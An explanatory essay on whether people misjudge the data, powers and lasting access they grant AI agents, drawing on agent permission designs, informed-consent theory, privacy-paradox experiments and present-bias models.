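# Do people misjudge what they delegate to AI agents?

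## What a person hands over when an AI agent takes a task

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, files, a web browser or a payment card. A person delegates to an agent by giving it a task, along with the access and discretion to carry it out. People now delegate coding, correspondence, shopping and travel, which gives agents their data and the power to act in their name. Whether people judge well what they hand over is disputed. Part of the reason to suspect they don't is the privacy paradox, a finding from privacy economics that people who say they are concerned about their data often disclose it for little in return. The question matters because many agent products rely on the user's approval as a safeguard, which is weak if the user misunderstands what the approval covers.

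### From a request to a booking

A traveller might type "book my trip to the conference". Products that accept such a request are already on sale. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and booking the trip illustrates that loop.

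The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which developers call a harness, sends it the traveller's request, a list of the tools it may call and any notes the product has kept from earlier conversations. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for the registration email. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Once the model has the dates, it makes further tool calls to check the calendar for clashes, search for flights, fill in the airline's booking form and pay. The running record of results is the agent's working memory. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

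The harness carries out the actions, so permissions are enforced there and not in the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. If the traveller adds "only look at emails about the conference", the model will probably comply, but it will still have the same access to the mailbox.

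### Data, power, discretion and time

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) puts it: the transfer of authority to execute a task.

The study examines whether agents then use that authority as users expect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter standard for delegation, which also requires that responsibility and accountability pass to the agent and that both sides have clear boundaries and a clear statement of intent. The traveller's six words provide very little of this, but they still give the agent authority. Because a person can judge one part of what they hand over well and another badly, it helps to consider access to data, power to act, discretion over means, and duration separately.

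For the trip, the agent needs only the conference dates, the name on the passport and perhaps a loyalty number. People seldom hand over such facts one at a time. Signing an agent in to websites or enabling apps can expose emails, files and account settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since retired. The mailbox that holds the registration email also holds letters from the bank and the clinic. Granting access that the task does not need is called over-permissioning, and OpenAI advised users to avoid it by enabling only the apps that the current task requires. However, *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), an issue brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, notes that agents may be most valuable where they handle highly sensitive data, such as a person's mail, calendar or finances. Old bookings in the mailbox, for example, might show the agent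 that the traveller always takes an aisle seat.

Giving an agent access to information is different from giving it power to act. An agent that can read a calendar need not be able to accept invitations, and one that can compare fares need not be able to buy. Designers can limit this power narrowly. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes tying permissions to a time interval, so a user might let an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and could revoke that authority sooner. A live demonstration of a flight purchase in November 2026 limited the agent more tightly, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user approved the exact booking and price, and the payment system checked the transaction against that approval and would have stopped the payment if they differed. The agent never saw the card number. No date was given for a public release.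 Travellers also depend on third parties, since United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers, as Stoltz reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026).

Discretion over means is whatever the request leaves open about how to do the task. Berrick considers it characteristic of recent agents that users supply the task but neither users nor designers specify how to accomplish it. For the trip, this discretion covers the airline, the number of stops, the hotel, and whether to pay more for a refundable fare. Adding detail does not always remove it. Mills (2026) notes in *Seeking Value* that a request to book "within company policy" leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions govern the booking. Discretion also makes it harder to tell where overreach begins, meaning an action or use of data that goes beyond the task. If the agent emailed the organisers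 to ask for a hotel discount, one traveller might consider it good service and another an intrusion.

People can easily overlook how long an agent's access lasts, because it often has no obvious end once the task is done. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which the agent operates on a remote computer, a sign-in persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The traveller's airline session may therefore still be open after they return from the conference. Information from a connected app can also outlast the connection, because ChatGPT may retain relevant details if the user has switched on its memory feature, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

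### How agents obtain permission

A person sometimes gives permission only once, when connecting an account. The traveller signs in to the mail provider, looks over the requested permissions and accepts them. This step determines what the agent can reach. Changing ChatGPT's permission settings later affects only when it asks before using that access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that these changes do not revoke access already granted. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account.

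The agent can also show permission prompts as it works, each asking the user to allow or refuse one action or one use of data. By default, the cloud browser shows one before it opens a new website. OpenAI also designs it to seek confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse or that commit the user, such as a booking or a payment. A prompt lets the user decide once the facts are known, such as the flight and its price. The drawback is that there can be too many prompts. At a webinar reported on by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic warned that asking before every access could produce "consent fatigue", much as people learned to dismiss cookie banners.

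Standing rules reduce the number of prompts by deciding in advance whether an agent may take a class of actions, must ask first, or may never take them. ChatGPT can be set to ask before every app action, to allow reads or low-risk actions, or to allow everything. Claude Code always checks refusals first, so a broad refusal overrides a narrower permission. A person can create a standing rule while answering a prompt. Many of Claude Code's prompts offer a "don't ask again" option, and Anthropic explains that for some kinds of action, choosing it saves a rule for future sessions in the same project. Other rules are defaults, which apply when a person chooses nothing. For example, ChatGPT allows low-risk app actions unless another setting overrides this.

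With automated review, a second model decides, instead of the user, whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Auto-approve lets the agent act without asking the user about each action, with or without this kind of review. The cloud browser offers both options. In one setting, ChatGPT checks each web address and asks the user only if it looks unsafe. Another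 setting, which OpenAI advises against, allows every site.

A single trip can involve all of these. The traveller might have connected the mailbox months ago, set a standing rule that lets the agent read the calendar, and left routine browsing to automated review, so that on the day they decide only whether to pay for the flight.

### Informed consent, applied to the trip

Informed consent, a doctrine that took shape in medicine, is permission that a person gives freely after learning and understanding what it permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that such consent is always to an act under a particular description. The description matters for the trip because "buy a ticket" and "buy a non-refundable ticket with two stops" may describe the same purchase. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in an entry also titled *Informed Consent*, list seven components.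 Assuming that the traveller is competent to decide, four matter most here: disclosure, understanding, free choice and an act of authorization.

Beauchamp and Faden limit disclosure to material information. A risk is material if a reasonable person needs to understand it to choose among the alternatives. The traveller would presumably want to know that the agent can search all their mail and that it may pick a non-refundable fare. A connection screen can show the mail access, but it can describe the refund risk only in general terms because nobody has searched for flights yet. Some of what an agent will do cannot be foreseen at all.

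People may not understand what they are agreeing to even after full disclosure. Participants in medical trials tend to overestimate the benefits and play down the risks, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a form listing every serious risk may be too long to comprehend. A traveller may read that an app can "send email" without realising that this includes a message to the conference organisers. The traveller's consent may still be valid. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a person can give valid consent without understanding everything that the other party ought to disclose.

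Usually nobody forces the traveller to use an agent. But an employer may require a particular booking tool, and in a managed ChatGPT workspace the employer's policy can determine which prompts appear. Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of decent alternatives makes a choice involuntary, so the traveller's consent may still be free, but their acceptance is weaker evidence of what they wanted.

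A click is most easily confused with consent when a person authorizes an agent to act. Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person intentionally authorizes something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from others' control. In the second, an approval counts as consent because it satisfies an institution's rules. A traveller who checks the flight and price before confirming has plausibly consented in both senses. A traveller who taps "always allow" to clear the screen has given an approval that the software will act on, but may not have authorized much in the first sense.

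A strict reading of these conditions would rule out delegation, since a person who must approve every step has handed over very little. The same problem arises in medicine. Bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, but many patients want to give it, and a waiver is easier to defend if the patient can withdraw it at any time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for robust consent also increases with risk, impact and privacy. On that view, the traveller could reasonably let the agent choose the seat, but the agent should still ask clearly before it spends the money or opens medical correspondence.

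### What would count as misjudging

Misjudgement concerns whether a person granted the right things, which is a separate question from consent, or how they came to grant them. A traveller who reads nothing may still, by luck, connect exactly the accounts the trip requires. There are three possible standards for calling a grant mistaken: what the task needed, what the person said earlier they wanted, and what the person regrets later.

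A delegation can be judged by whether the access matched the task, whether it fit what the person had said before, and whether they regret it later, but these standards can conflict. Suppose a traveller said in January that no software should read their private mail, then connected their whole mailbox to an agent in May to save ten minutes. The task needed only one email, so the access was too wide, and it contradicted what the traveller had said in January. But the trip was pleasant, and the traveller regrets nothing. Now suppose the traveller connected only a calendar and a card, the agent bought a cheap non-refundable fare, and the organisers moved the conference. The traveller regrets the delegation, although the access matched the task and contradicted nothing they had said before.

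Each of these measures is imperfect. Comparing what a person grants with what the task needs requires someone to decide what it needs, which is hard when extra data would improve the result. Comparing it with what the person said earlier can mislead, because they may have been answering an abstract question or may have since changed their mind for good reason. Regret depends on luck and on what people find out. They may never learn what an agent read when they granted it too much, or notice the time they could have saved by granting more.

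Misjudgement is systematic when people's errors lean in one direction rather than scattering in both. A person's error is the access they grant minus the access the chosen yardstick calls for. The average error measures the lean, and the spread around that average measures the scatter. Suppose the trip needs two connected accounts. If five travellers connect one account and five connect three, all ten are wrong, but the average error is zero. If all ten connect four, the average error is two accounts, and a better default might help all of them. Counting accounts is a crude measure because a mailbox exposes far more than a loyalty card.

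There are three competing views of what such measurements would show. The first is that people predictably delegate more than they would want to on reflection, because the convenience is immediate and the downsides are delayed or hidden. The second is that people delegate reasonably given what they can know, since checking takes effort and the benefits are often worth the risk. The third is that no one can know in advance what they are delegating, because the agent chooses its steps only as it works.

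## What privacy research found about concern and disclosure

All three views draw on research into the privacy paradox, a term that goes back to work by Brown in 2001 and by Norberg and colleagues in 2007. This research concerns telling a company something about oneself, which is a simpler act than delegation. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, a review of the research, cites an estimate that people value their browsing history at about seven euros. If people reveal more than they intend to when a website asks for one fact, they may also hand an agent more than they intend to. How far that inference holds depends on what the experiments measured.

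### Concerned shoppers and a talkative bot

An early experiment on the paradox used a shopping assistant. *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) compared what shoppers said about privacy with what they then revealed. In December 2000, 206 volunteers, nearly all of them students, came to a computer laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. They spent their own money if they bought anything, and a lottery gave one in ten the right to a 60% discount.

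Before shopping, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, what kinds of personal data they would reveal online. Each also signed one of two privacy statements. The mild version said that their data would go to a reputable European company and listed their rights under EU law. The harsh version said that their data would go to an anonymous recipient and that the researchers did not know what would happen to it after that.

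An animated bot named Luci then offered to recommend products based on the answers to up to 56 multiple-choice questions. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others were more personal than a customer would expect, and a few were deliberately out of place, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was. Every question had a "no answer" button, and the researchers told the volunteers that refusing to answer was preferable to lying.

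The 171 shoppers in the final analysis answered about 86% of the questions on average. In a preliminary study, 39 people judged about a third of the questions (32% for cameras, 39% for jackets) to be relatively illegitimate for a shop to ask. Even if all the questions the shoppers left unanswered were of this kind, they still answered more than half of such questions on average.

Spiekermann and colleagues sorted the shoppers into four groups by their questionnaire answers and measured their behaviour in two ways. The first was whether shoppers entered their home address on a page shown before the questions began, which gave no reason for the request and had a button to continue without it. The second was a three-level index of disclosure to Luci, which gave more weight to an answer if the question seemed illegitimate, unimportant or difficult.

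| Group, by stated concern | Shoppers | Gave home address | Top level of disclosure to Luci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 64% | 100% |
| Concerned about identity (name, address, email) | 34 | 24% | 97% |
| Averse to profiling (interests, hobbies, health) | 45 | 36% | 78% |
| "Privacy fundamentalists" (concerned about both) | 50 | 26% | 78% |

Spiekermann and colleagues stress how little the fundamentalists held back, with an answer rate only ten percentage points below that of the marginally concerned. But stated concern did predict who gave a home address, which was a plain request unrelated to choosing a jacket. Marginally concerned shoppers gave theirs more than twice as often as fundamentalists, though about a quarter of the fundamentalists also gave one when nobody needed it. The privacy statement made no detectable difference to how much shoppers told Luci, although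 the harsh version should have alarmed anyone who took it in.

The setting probably encouraged people to answer. The researchers had told them that the search engine would not work adequately without truthful answers, and shoppers who came to buy a jacket had some reason to help the bot choose one. In the debriefing, most shoppers said they liked the conversation, including some who had expressed privacy concerns beforehand. Still, users of AI agents are in a similar situation, because they too reveal things while trying to get something done.

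### What people knew about their own exposure

One possible explanation is that people don't realise what others can do with their data. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), in *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, looked into this with an online survey in May 2004. They paid 119 respondents $16 each and described the survey as one about "e-commerce preferences" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on privacy. The respondents were young (24 on average) and all had some higher education, so they probably knew more about the internet than most Americans at the time.

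About 89% of respondents said they were moderately or very concerned about privacy. At least three quarters had taken some step to protect it, such as breaking off a purchase or entering false information in a form. But about 22% had revealed their Social Security number in return for discounts, better services or recommendations.

More than 80% of respondents reasonably expected merchants to use purchase data for marketing, but they did much worse on what happens when someone combines data. Acquisti and Grossklags asked respondents how likely it was that a stranger could uniquely identify them from their date of birth, sex and zip code, and 69% put the probability at 50% or less. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had estimated that those three facts may single out 87% of the US population.

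Another question was who, apart from the buyer and the merchant, has data about a credit card purchase. About 35% answered "nobody", leaving out their own bank. Acquisti and Grossklags point out that most of these people would surely have included the bank if prompted. They knew the bank had the data but did not think of it, so more disclosure might not fix this.

The survey also suggests which way people err. Respondents estimated how many Americans had suffered identity theft in 2003, giving a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. For 64%, the range was too narrow, and nearly three quarters of that group had underestimated the risk. Errors that lean in one direction like this would count as systematic misjudgement, but the finding concerns only one statistic, and believing that identity theft is rare is not the same as disclosing too much.

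Concern did not reliably lead people to find out more, either. Among the highly concerned, 41% admitted that they rarely read privacy policies, and only 46% said they had informed themselves about whether and how their employer or university monitored them. This could reflect carelessness or a reasonable judgment that privacy policies are not worth the time it takes to read them. Acquisti and Grossklags say that such mismatches do not imply irrational or reckless behaviour. They suspect a mixture of missing information, limited ability to process it, and psychological biases such as hyperbolic discounting. They accept that confirming the role of these biases generally requires experiments.

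### A price that depends on the starting point

Instead of asking people about their attitudes, an experiment can present the same options to different people in different ways. If people have a settled idea of what their privacy is worth, the presentation should not affect their choices. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to complete a short survey about spending money, and 349 took part. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment began when the shoppers came to collect their reward, a Visa gift card.

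One card held $10, and the researchers promised not to link the shopper's name to her purchases. The other held $12, and the researchers would link her name to her purchases. Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and then learned that they could swap it for the identified $12 card. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 card. Two more groups started with neither card and chose between them, with the descriptions in opposite orders.

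The starting card should make no difference to a shopper with stable preferences. Let u(m, p) be the value she places on having m dollars at privacy level p. She should take the anonymous card whenever u(10, anonymous) is greater than u(12, identified), and neither value depends on which card she starts with. Because the researchers assigned the starting cards without regard to preference, each group should have contained a similar mix of people who care about privacy and people who don't. Similar shares of each group should therefore have ended up with the anonymous card, but the shares differed.

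| How the shopper met the choice | Took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous card | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Started with the identified card | 6 of 62 (10%) |

Half of the shoppers who were first given an anonymous card refused to give up their anonymity for $2, but only one in ten of those first given a card that wasn't anonymous would pay $2 to become anonymous. Confusion probably doesn't explain the difference, because 96% of a control group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

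Economists call the lowest payment for which a person will give something up their willingness to accept, and the most they will pay to get it their willingness to pay. Willingness to accept is usually larger, and the standard explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Acquisti and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 5.5 between the two for privacy, compared with an average of 2.9 in studies of ordinary private goods. This comparison is rough because they assumed that every shopper valued her privacy at either nothing or exactly $2, which makes the ratio of prices roughly the ratio of 52% to 10%. The gap between those two shares is large and statistically significant.

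The effect of order is also less certain than the effect of the starting card. The difference between 42% and 27% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Acquisti, John and Loewenstein also ran one order on the first weekend and the other on the next, according to an earlier draft of *What is privacy worth?*, so the two groups of shoppers may have differed. By contrast, both groups that started with a card took part on the same weekend, in alternating hours.

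The draft includes a second, hypothetical experiment with 240 people in hospital cafeterias. Of those who imagined starting with an anonymous $10 card, 60% said they would keep it, whether the identified alternative held $12 or $14. Follow-up questions suggested that the extra money had no effect because most people's valuations of privacy clustered near the extremes, either below 25 cents or above $11. The two clusters disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with an umbrella in place of privacy. These were imaginary choices, so the amounts deserve little weight. But if valuations do split this way, a single price, such as seven euros for a browsing history, may match few people's valuations.

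Small rewards, the order of options and a few reassuring words also affected the privacy choices of students at MIT. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment as part of a project that distributed Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates. The students had to choose a digital wallet, the software for holding and spending the currency, and their choice affected how exposed they were to surveillance by companies, the government and the public. The researchers randomised the order of the wallets. The small difference in effort this created changed which wallets the students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences.

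Athey and colleagues also found that students who read reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection were less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever preferences they had stated. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices match those preferences.

In the study of rewards, a small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy, so the loss of privacy fell partly on other people. This makes the result weaker evidence about how people value their own data than descriptions of it often suggest. It may be more relevant to agents, though, because a mailbox is full of other people's messages.

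Some of this has an innocent explanation, since a student who had never used Bitcoin might reasonably have taken the first wallet on the list as a recommendation. But effort also affects choices that internet users face all the time. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, reports that users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the banner did not steer them, and that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted them towards whatever was easier to reach.

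### Whether the gap is an artefact of measurement

A long-standing objection to the privacy paradox is that the usual evidence for it compares a general attitude with one specific act. A person can be very concerned about privacy and still see no harm in telling a shop their jacket size, just as someone who values exercise may take the lift when carrying a suitcase. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues on these grounds that the privacy paradox is not a paradox, since attitudes express how people value privacy across many contexts while behaviour reflects a choice about risk in one of them.

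Acquisti and Grossklags raised the same problem in 2005, citing earlier work in psychology, and tried to avoid it by comparing specific concerns with specific acts. Of the respondents who were highly concerned about companies collecting their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a supermarket loyalty card using their real details. Of those who worried specifically about credit card fraud and identity theft, only 26% used credit alerts, which warn people of possible misuse.

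The mismatch still appears in a closer comparison, although each of these pairs has a weakness. A person might object to most companies having their address but trust the supermarket with it. About a third of the respondents who had never put an alert on their credit report did not know that they could, so their inaction is very little evidence of how much they cared.

The Berlin experiment gives some support to the objection that general questions about privacy don't match specific acts of disclosure. Most of the identity-concerned shoppers refused to give their home address, the request that most closely matched their stated concern. But shoppers who had specifically objected to profiling still gave Luci most of the material for a profile, which is harder to explain this way. The mismatch therefore probably accounts for part of the gap between concern and disclosure, but I see no way to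 estimate how much from these figures.

The objection does not apply to the gift-card result, because Acquisti and colleagues compared two groups of people choosing between the same two cards, rather than comparing people's attitudes with their actions. Nor does it apply to the MIT result, where the researchers randomized the order of the wallets. Even if the paradox vanished under better measurement, small changes in presentation would still alter what people give away.

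Later research has not settled how large the gap is. A 2025 systematic review by Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, covered 179 empirical studies, with a focus on connected devices, artificial intelligence, augmented reality and big data. Most of the studies that bore on the paradox confirmed it, including studies of social robots, AI-based public services and smart home devices, but a count of confirmations doesn't show how large the effect is. Herriger and colleagues also note that researchers have largely neglected actual behaviour and studied stated intentions instead, which is a serious weakness in research on whether people act on their stated concerns.

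The review also found some opposite results. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues on connected devices, participants disclosed less than they had said they would. Unfamiliarity may explain this, because people who don't know a technology can overestimate or underestimate its risks and benefits.

Herriger and colleagues think that much of the confusion comes from leaving out context. They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whose data it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it, and under what conditions. Only five of the 179 studies specified most of these, and 142 did not specify the conditions at all. A respondent who says "I would share my health data" may be picturing a doctor, while the researcher has an advertiser in mind. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) also reinterprets the seemingly paradoxical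 choices, attributing them to uncertainty about risk.

### From disclosing a fact to delegating a power

These experiments show that people readily reveal personal facts when asked in the middle of something they want to do, and that the way a choice is set up can change what they reveal. Whether they reveal too much depends on the standard used. Many of Luci's customers revealed more than they had said was acceptable, and more than choosing a camera required, but most of them enjoyed the conversation. In the gift card experiment, 52% of one group and 10% of another protected their privacy when facing the same options. Something irrelevant must have swayed at least one group, but without a standard for the right amount of privacy, we can't tell whether the first group protected too much or the second too little.

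Delegation adds difficulties that Luci's customers did not face. They could see exactly what each question asked for and could decline to answer any one of them. A person who connects a mailbox to an agent gives it access to years of half-forgotten messages with one decision.

The possible harms differ as well. A shop that knows someone's address can misuse it or sell it, so the customer mainly has to judge whether to trust the shop. An agent with a payment card can also do damage by mistake, such as by booking the wrong week, so the user has to judge the agent's competence as well as the company's intentions. Someone could be good at one of these judgements but not the other.

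Other differences might make people judge delegation better than disclosure. When an agent uses a power, it often leaves a visible trace, such as a charge on a card statement or a reply from a hotel, whereas people seldom find out where their zip code went. Users can also withdraw a power, although this doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent, and the benefit of delegating is usually larger than $2. The closest parallel in the review by Herriger and colleagues is Menard and Bott's study of connected devices, in which people who were more aware of the data collection were more willing to disclose. Menard and Bott suggest that this is because the devices are of little use without the data. An agent is also of little use if it can't access the calendar it is supposed to manage, so a user who grants it a lot of access may understand the trade-off.

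## The view that people misjudge in a predictable direction

A person can understand a trade-off well and still act against their own judgement. In *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (2004), the economist Alessandro Acquisti argues that people who sincerely want to protect their privacy often fail to, because protection takes effort now and the harm it prevents comes later, if at all. If the same holds for AI agents, people's errors should lean towards granting too much access.

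### Why concerned people give way

Acquisti and Grossklags (2003), in *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting*, pointed out that the cost of using a protective technology is fairly certain and immediate, while people may think of a later loss as both small and unlikely. A year later, Acquisti argued that even someone with full information and the ability to process it might act against their better judgement, for psychological reasons such as hyperbolic discounting.

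This view differs from its rivals because it allows for people who see the risk, believe it is serious and still do too little about it, as in Acquisti's model. Telling them more about the risk would have a limited effect. If people were merely unsure of the risk, as *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* suggests, their choices could be reasonable given what they knew.

People may still care about their privacy. *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2021) distinguishes the privacy people want from the privacy they achieve. It describes Facebook users in Carnegie Mellon University's network. In 2005, 86% of them showed their date of birth publicly, but by 2009 only 22% did. Then Facebook changed its interface, and other profile details that many of these users had tried to hide became public again. Someone who saw only the 2010 profiles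 might have concluded that the users had stopped caring.

The same three researchers also answer the objection that a general attitude shouldn't be expected to predict a specific act. Their review *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (2015) cites a study of people who were extremely concerned about strangers finding out their sexual orientation, political views and partner's name. Of these people, 48% publicly revealed their sexual orientation online, 47% their politics and 21% their partner's name. Their concern was therefore about the same kinds of information they revealed. The figures would be more informative alongside those for unconcerned users, who may have revealed much more.

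### How present bias reverses a plan

Economists usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes in one period and 8.1 if it comes in two. A person who discounts this way never reverses a plan just because time has passed, since the relative weight of any two dates stays the same.

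Real people do reverse their plans. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most would be inclined to put the work off. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern with a discount rate that is high for short delays and lower for long ones. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review, traces the idea to work by Ainslie in 1975 and includes 78 empirical studies of present bias, the extra weight that people give to what happens now.

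The simplest version, which Acquisti adopted, adds one number to the standard model. If u₀ is the payoff now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in later periods, the person values the whole stream at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

A later payoff is therefore multiplied by β (beta) and by δ raised to the power of the delay. This is the standard model when β = 1, but when β is below 1, every later payoff loses the same further share of its value, however long the delay.

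Acquisti used this to explain why surveys and behaviour disagree. Suppose protecting yourself costs c and prevents an expected harm of h that would come n periods later. If you answer a survey in advance, both the cost and the harm are in the future. β multiplies both and cancels out, so you intend to protect yourself if c is less than δⁿh. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and β multiplies only the harm, so you protect yourself only if c is less than βδⁿh. For example, take δ = 1, β = 0.5, c = 5 and h = 7. In advance, 5 is less than 7, so you sincerely say you would protect yourself. When the time comes, 5 is more than 3.5, so you don't, even though your estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

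Under this formula, present bias stops people from protecting themselves in a single choice only if the effort is at least β times the discounted harm. It therefore can't explain why someone would skip a ten-second precaution against a harm they consider enormous, unless the model also assumes that people keep putting the precaution off.

### Why knowing about the problem may not help

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish between naive and sophisticated people with present bias. Naive people believe that from tomorrow they will act as they now think best, while sophisticated people know that they will be just as tempted tomorrow. Acquisti illustrates the difference with made-up costs for someone who can buy protection now or wait and risk an intrusion in the next period.

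| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protection | 5 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Expected cost of an intrusion | – | 7 | 9 | 15 |

With δ = 1, a person without present bias accepts 5 at once. A naive person with β = 0.5 compares 5 now with half of 7 and waits. They then compare 6 with half of 9, and 8 with half of 15, and wait each time. They end up with the largest risk, although they correctly perceived at every step that the risk was growing.

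A sophisticated person foresees that they would put it off in period 3 and face the cost of 15. In period 2 that cost feels like 7.5, so they would rather do it then, at a cost of 6. But they also foresee this in period 1, when a cost of 6 next period feels like only 3, so they don't do it immediately at a cost of 5. Their self-knowledge therefore shortens the delay to one period.

Being aware of one's own present bias can also make matters worse when the reward comes first. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a coupon for one film, and the films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. A person without present bias waits for the best film. A naive person with β = 0.5 halves the value of any later film, so they wait until the third week, when 8 beats half of 13. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees giving in that week. Waiting in the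 second week would therefore bring only half of 8, so they would take the 5. Because they foresee that too, waiting in the first week would bring only half of 5, so they use the coupon on the worst film. Acquisti suggests that privacy advocates may reason in a similar way, since someone who thinks it unrealistic to guard against every intrusion has less reason to resist today. Similarly, a user who is sure they will eventually connect their mailbox to an agent may see little reason to wait.

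### The same arithmetic applied to an agent

The argument applies to delegation only if the agent's help comes now, limiting its access takes effort now, and the harm from wide access comes later. The conference trip seems to fit. Connecting a whole mailbox takes a few taps, while giving the agent only the registration email might mean finding the message, copying out the details and declining the wider access that the product offers.

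Some possible harms take a long time to appear. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned about a user's preferences and willingness to pay, and that keep their memory across sessions and platforms. What an agent learns from one booking could therefore affect what the traveller pays for another. Users may also lose skills that they stop practising. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, over-delegation falls when each task done with AI carries a perceived penalty that makes people account for the long-run value of their own skill. The result is theoretical, but it illustrates a loss that is easy to overlook when delegating a task.

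Suppose the finished task is worth 10 to the traveller immediately. Broad access has an expected later loss of 9. Narrow access takes 5 in set-up effort now and has an expected later loss of 2. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 1.

| | Planned ahead | At the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 0.6 × 9 = 4.6 |
| Narrow access | 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.8 |

When the traveller plans ahead, narrow access is the better option. Strictly, β multiplies every amount in the column for planning ahead, which makes the values 0.6 and 1.8, but the order is the same. At the moment of choice, broad access looks better because the set-up effort still counts in full while the later costs are discounted. Judged by their own plan, the traveller loses 2 by choosing broad access.

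In a one-off choice like this, a sophisticated traveller does no better than a naive one. The sophisticated traveller can predict that they will choose broad access, but the prediction doesn't change how they weigh the options. It helps only if it leads them to bind themselves beforehand, perhaps with a standing rule that the agent may never read the mailbox, which a naive traveller sees no need for.

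The traveller could also connect everything today and narrow the access later. Narrowing it would take 5 in effort and avoid 7 in expected harm. Doing it today doesn't seem worthwhile, because 5 is more than 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. Doing it tomorrow does, because tomorrow's effort feels like only 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is less than 4.2. When tomorrow comes, the sums are the same. As long as one more day adds little to the risk, a naive person can put off the task for months, and many connections stay open until someone closes them.

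### Present bias is stronger for effort than for money

The example assumed a β of 0.6. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that measured values of β depend on what people are waiting for. On three consecutive days, their online participants chose how much tedious typing to do at different rates of pay, either that day or on a later one. All the money arrived on the evening of the third day, so the researchers could separately vary whether the work and the payment were immediate.

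Participants took on about 14% more typing for a later day than for the same day. Paying them immediately rather than later changed the amount by about 1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.93 to 1.09 for money.

The final sample was small, at 80 of the 138 people who started. Some dropped out, and Cerrone and colleagues also excluded those whose answers most often broke certain expected patterns. One pattern was choosing at least as much work for a later day as for an earlier one. Excluding people who often did the opposite probably makes present bias for effort look somewhat stronger than it is.

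A plausible reason for the difference between effort and money is that people can save money or move it around, so they needn't enjoy it on the day they are paid. But they feel effort when they make it, and usually can't pass it to anyone else.

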